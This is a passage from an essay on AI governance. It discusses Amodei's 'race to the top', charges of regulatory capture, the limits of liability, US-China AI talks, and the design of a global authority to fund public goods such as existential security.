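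Amodei has long hoped to get rivals to act in another way, through what he calls a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. This turns part of a public good into a private benefit, since a company that contributes gets better staff. It probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company would lose part of its lead. Amodei now says "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

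#### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, charged that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Some critics who want more regulation share the concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

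The details of a rule determine whom it helps. If audits cost every company 10, a company with revenue of 1,000 loses 1% of its revenue and one with revenue of 50 loses 20%, so the rule protects large companies. A waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models helps followers, who can catch up while the leader waits. Regulatory capture is therefore a strong reason to let someone other than the regulated companies write the rules and to exempt small companies from fixed costs, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

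Sacks prefers to let the companies act on their own. In September he said they could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline them (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thinks the fears are exaggerated, and told CBS News that they were becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). If the risks are small, he is right that slowing down would do little good.

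If the harms are large, the free-rider problem makes voluntary restraint unlikely. Liability helps with moderate harms, but a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of the cost, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

#### The United States and China

The last of Amodei's three steps depends mainly on the United States and China, which should make an agreement easier than one among ten countries. The two governments have made a little progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports on their September summit. After a second meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump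 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

The United States and China remain far from a binding limit on AI. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

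Two features make a deal harder to reach than the small number of parties suggests. Each country may care about its military position relative to the other, so it needs to be confident that both will slow down by the same amount. AI research is also much harder to observe from outside than steel production or refrigerant sales. Amodei's embedded evaluators are partly meant to solve this, but neither government has let the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

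Access to computer chips could serve as a reward for joining an agreement, much as access to trade did in the Montreal Protocol. Amodei instead wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety. That may protect the American lead, but the controls give China no reason to join if they stay in place regardless of what it does.

### Whether to create a global authority

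A world authority that could tax every state would solve the free-rider problem that treaties struggle with. Krier's argument that the state must forbid threats to civilisation also seems to support such an authority when the threat is global. But Carlsmith's worry about control applies to a world authority at least as strongly.

The first danger is that a tax authority with enough power to make the strongest state pay could use that power for other purposes. Its mandate might limit the tax to, say, 1% of income and list the goods it may fund, but no one could enforce those limits on an authority too strong to resist.

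One answer is to separate ruling on violations from punishing them. When a country breaks the rules of the World Trade Organization, the organisation can authorise the country that suffered to retaliate, but it doesn't punish the offender itself. A fund for existential security could likewise rule on who owes what and leave its members to impose the tariffs. This arrangement weakens enforcement. Since 2019 the United States has also kept the trade organisation's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of judges, so when a country that loses a case appeals, the appeal can't be heard.

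Whether the authority causes stagnation depends on what it controls. A small levy leaves people free to invent and compete, but a mandate to slow dangerous technology could expand to cover useful technology. Rules that reduced annual growth only from 3% to 2.9% would still leave the economy about 18% smaller after two centuries. Goldstein and Salib make a similar objection to the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. Growth of 3% would make the economy more than 350 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before any radical change would have to stop even modest growth.

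A global authority could also lock in the values of whoever founded it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that lock-in is likely, because the best-known argument for it assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and no such institution has ever existed. They think elections, individual rights and the separation of powers would prevent one from forming. That is reassuring in a world of liberal democracies, but much less so if states plan to build an authority that none of them can defy. Such an authority would need regular elections and a mandate that expires unless its members renew it.

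#### Federal levels and the right to leave

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future with many levels of government, in which the broadest levels make the fewest demands. For public goods, this suggests that each good should be provided by the smallest level that contains nearly everyone who benefits. A city would pay for its parks, a planet for its asteroid defence, and a civilisation only for protection against dangers that could spread between stars. The broadest authority would then need less money and less power, and fewer people would pay for things they didn't want.

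People could also escape a bad government at the lower levels by moving. The right to leave is a strong protection against abuse, but it can bring back free-riding. If an owner moved to Mars to avoid the asteroid tax but kept its factories on Earth, the factories would still be protected from asteroids. Taxing the factories instead of the owner would solve that case. It wouldn't work for research, since a theorem is as useful on Mars as on Earth, or for moral public goods, which people can value from any distance.

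For goods like these, a government could let dissenters redirect their payments without reducing them. Italian taxpayers similarly choose whether the state or one of several religious bodies receives 0.8% of income tax revenue. An owner who objected to funding wilderness reserves could send its 20 to medical research. Pretending to object would save no money, so owners would lose their main reason to lie. Some free-riding would remain, because an owner that wanted both goods might leave the reserves to others and give to the research that helped it most. A government could let owners redirect payments freely among moral causes while requiring everyone to pay for asteroid defence.
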